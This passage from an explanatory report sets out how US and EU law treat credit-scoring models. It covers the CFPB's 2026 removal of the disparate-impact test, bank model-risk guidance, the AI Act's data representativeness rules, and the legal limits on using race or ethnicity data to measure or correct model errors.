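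The CFPB published a rule on April 22, 2026, effective July 21, that removed the effects test and added a statement that the Act does not provide for it. Lenders remain liable for disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. This includes using a neutral criterion as a proxy for such a characteristic, if the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. Knowing that a score is less accurate for one group is not obviously the same as intending to disadvantage that group.

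The legal dispute is whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact liability, which is liability for discriminatory effects. The Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics but does not mention effects. The CFPB argues that the Act does not allow such liability, citing a 2015 Supreme Court decision on the Fair Housing Act. That decision gave central importance to the words "otherwise make unavailable", which do not appear in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Opponents reply that the Court also found disparate-impact liability in a section of the Fair Housing Act that lacks such words. The CFPB answers that a neighboring exemption in that section would make no sense without such liability, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no comparable exemption.

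Opponents also have strong evidence from the history of the Act. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cited the Supreme Court's leading disparate-impact case as a guide. Regulators adopted the effects test the following year, relying on such reports. The CFPB does not deny that the reports support the test, but considers them insufficient without support in the statute's text. A court's decision will probably depend on whether it agrees.

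Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and many critics argued that disparate-impact claims matter especially for automated scoring, where intent is hard to prove. The CFPB responded that disparate-impact liability could burden developers of AI models that might expand access to credit. It also feared that lenders would adjust their policies by race to avoid being sued. Both effects are plausible, but critics pointed out that the proposal gave no examples of lenders making such adjustments.

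The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued on October 29, 2026, in the federal court for the District of Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They also challenge the rule's narrower ban on discouraging applicants and its new limits on special lending programs. According to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*, this was the second suit in an ongoing legal dispute.

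Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep testing for disparate impact because they can still be liable for it under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. A mortgage lender using the purchased score faces a federal legal risk that a credit card issuer using the same score may not. The CFPB has no authority over many car dealers that lend to their customers. The Federal Reserve's separate version of Regulation B, *12 CFR Part 202*, covers those dealers and still contained the effects test in September 2026.

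### Model risk guidance for American banks

Bank supervisors treat a purchased score as a possible source of losses. On April 17, 2026, the three federal banking agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve published as SR 26-2. It covers statistical models, including ordinary scorecards, and most AI models, but not generative AI or AI agents.

The guidance has several passages that bear on the example:

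- A bank should test a model on data from other samples and other periods, and assess the quality and relevance of its data.
- Using a model beyond its original purpose adds risk and calls for further analysis.
- A bank should validate a vendor's model and understand its development data, even though the vendor may keep some of the data or code secret.
- Monitoring should consider changes in products, clients, the relevance of the data and market conditions.
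- Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what actually happened. Persistent deviations beyond the bank's own thresholds may justify adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

These instructions suit the purchased score better than Regulation B's do. Under the guidance, a bank should generally validate a model before first using it, and a bank that has to start sooner should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Outcomes analysis could also detect the error in the high-risk band. But the guidance doesn't call for separate results by group of borrowers, so a bank could follow all of it and still overlook a group whose errors are offset by everyone else's.

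SR 26-2 replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. Under SR 11-7, a bank whose data were not representative of its portfolio was to track and analyze the problem so that users knew the model's limitations. SR 26-2 refers only to the data's quality and relevance, though a careful validator would probably still check whether the data are representative.

The guidance also has limited force. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and failing to follow it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. The guidance does not cover lenders outside banking organizations, but Regulation B applies to them as it does to banks.

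On the same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew separate guidance on credit scoring from 1997 in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The 1997 guidance included an appendix on safety and legal compliance. National banks now have general guidance on models instead of guidance written for scorecards. The OCC said that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

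### The European Union's AI Act

European law is more explicit about training data. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. It also classes systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance as high-risk. It is disputed whether a plain logistic regression scorecard counts as an AI system under the Act.

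Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the system will be used, and must take account of the place and setting of that use. Developers must look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. This happens when a lender trains a model only on borrowers its last model approved.

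These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, and the data need to be representative only for the purpose the provider declares. A provider that built its score for Germany may therefore have complied fully even if a lender uses it in Portugal. The lender, which the Act calls a deployer, must follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor how the system performs. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it for credit scoring. Breaches of these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

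The Act gives no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", and even perfectly representative data would not solve the problem in the example. Suppose the seller refits its straight line to a sample that matches the new market exactly, with the minority making up a tenth. The line now predicts default rates of 17.2, 12.2 and 7.1 percent for the three bands, and still understates the minority's risk by 1.1 points, compared with 1.7 before. A regulator who wants equal accuracy should therefore ask for evidence of accuracy in each group.

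As adopted, the Act applied these requirements from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. The original date stands unless that amendment became law before August 2, 2026.

### Capital models in European banks

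Some European banks also use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. An older law, the Capital Requirements Regulation of 2013, requires the data behind these models to be representative of the bank's actual borrowers or exposures. The lending standards in force when the data were generated must be comparable with the bank's current ones, and the economic conditions at that time must be relevant to current and foreseeable conditions.

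It also has a rule for data pooled from several banks, a situation similar to that of the purchased score. A bank may use a pool only if the other members' rating systems are similar to its own, the pool is representative of the portfolio the bank applies it to, and the bank uses the pool consistently over time. The lender in the example would have to show that it meets these conditions before using data on other lenders' customers to calculate its capital.

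Under guidelines that the European Banking Authority issued in 2017, a bank checks its training data by comparing them with its current portfolio on the range of loans covered, the definition of default, the distribution of the main risk characteristics, and lending and recovery policies. Comparing the risk characteristics tests for covariate shift. Comparing definitions and policies can reveal reasons why borrowers with the same file might now default at a different rate, which would be concept shift.

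If the data are inadequate, the bank must first correct its estimate as well as it can and then add a margin of conservatism to cover the remaining uncertainty. For example, if the corrected default rate is 12 percent and the margin is 2 percentage points, the bank calculates its capital as though the rate were 14 percent. This protects depositors if the bank has underestimated defaults. But if the bank also used the higher figure to set prices, borrowers from groups with little data would pay more because of the uncertainty.

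For capital purposes, training data must represent the bank's actual borrowers. This makes sense because a bank cannot lose money on loans it did not make, but it does not protect applicants the bank refuses. If a bank has never lent to a group, data that omit the group still represent its portfolio. Regulation B's definition is better for these applicants because it refers to applicants, including those who were not creditworthy, although selective labels make it hard to satisfy in full.

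### Correcting errors without using group membership

The checks described so far would not reveal an error caused by information missing from the file. In the thin-file example, the refitted model's sample is representative, the PSI is zero and outcomes match predictions in the score interval, yet the model's risk estimates are wrong for both newcomers and young locals. A lender can discover this only if it knows which borrowers are newcomers and which are young locals.

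In the United States, Regulation B prohibits lenders from considering race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, and generally from asking about them. Lenders must request some of this information for loans secured by the applicant's home. For other loans, lenders may ask as part of a self-test of their compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, if they tell applicants that answering is voluntary. They may not use the answers to evaluate anyone's creditworthiness.

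The table sets out how the law treats three uses of data on race or ethnicity in consumer lending.

| Use | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a model's errors by group | Allowed with mortgage data or a self-test; other lenders usually have to infer race | The AI Act allows it to providers if strictly necessary |
| Choosing weights for the training data | Unsettled, and legally risky | The AI Act's exception covers correcting bias as well as detecting it |
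| Deciding on an individual application | Prohibited | The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 excludes such data from the assessment |

Choosing weights is the hardest case. The reweighting methods of Coston and colleagues use group membership in training. Regulation B prohibits taking race into account "in any system of evaluating the creditworthiness of applicants", and a system whose builder chose the weights by race arguably does so. A lender could argue that it never considers an applicant's race, because the finished model treats any two applicants with the same file alike, but it would be taking a real risk by relying on that argument.

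The 2026 amendment made even the legal basis for measuring a model's errors less certain. A lender conducting a self-test must tell applicants that it is requesting information to monitor its compliance with the Act. If the Act prohibits only intentional discrimination, a lender may find it harder to explain why measuring a model's unintended errors tests compliance. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could still estimate the demographic make-up of their applicant pool from proxies such as surnames and addresses. The CFPB declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

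The EU's exception for sensitive data is clearer but narrow. A provider may process data on ethnicity, religion or health to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not suffice. It must restrict access, may not pass the data to others and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. Sex and age are outside this category, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them. The exception covers providers, but when a lender buys a score from a provider, the lender deals with the borrowers and could ask them for the data. The Commission's 2025 proposal would help in such cases by extending the exception to deployers, including the lender.

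The best argument for keeping group membership out of decisions is that people should not be treated as riskier because others of their race or sex defaulted. In Coots and colleagues' audit of an online lender, adding estimated race and sex to the risk model would have lowered approvals for Black applicants, a result that many people who want fairer lending would reject. The CFPB also argues that pressure to equalize outcomes leads lenders to treat individuals differently by race, which it says the constitutional guarantee of equal protection forbids.

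However, a group-blind model can also make people pay for other people's defaults, as newcomers do in the thin-file example. The price is no fairer to them just because the lender doesn't know they are newcomers.

These arguments conflict much more over using group membership in lending decisions than over using it to measure errors. Objecting to pricing loans by race is no reason to avoid measuring how often a model is wrong about people of each race. Measurement carries risks, since sensitive data can leak and a lender could misuse them, but restrictions like those in the AI Act address these risks directly. A lender that finds unequal errors can look for a remedy that does not need group membership.

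Regulation B allows lenders to use age in a model, unlike race or national origin, if the system meets the four statistical conditions and does not count an older applicant's age against them. Congress could in principle extend this approach to other characteristics, but it is easier to justify for age because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age, while few people change their race or national origin.

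The law also limits how a lender can obtain new data on a group it has rarely approved. Special purpose credit programs, which serve people who would not otherwise get credit, could once use race or sex to decide eligibility, but the 2026 amendment bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex in this way. These lenders can still design a program for people with little credit history, or approve a random sample of thin-file applicants, because neither requires them to know anyone's group.

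For the newcomers, lenders may legally be able to use the missing fact, immigration status. Regulation B allows them to ask about it and consider it, but not to consider national origin. The two overlap, so a lender that used immigration status as a proxy for national origin could still face a claim of intentional discrimination. Repayment records from the applicant's previous country would be legally safer.
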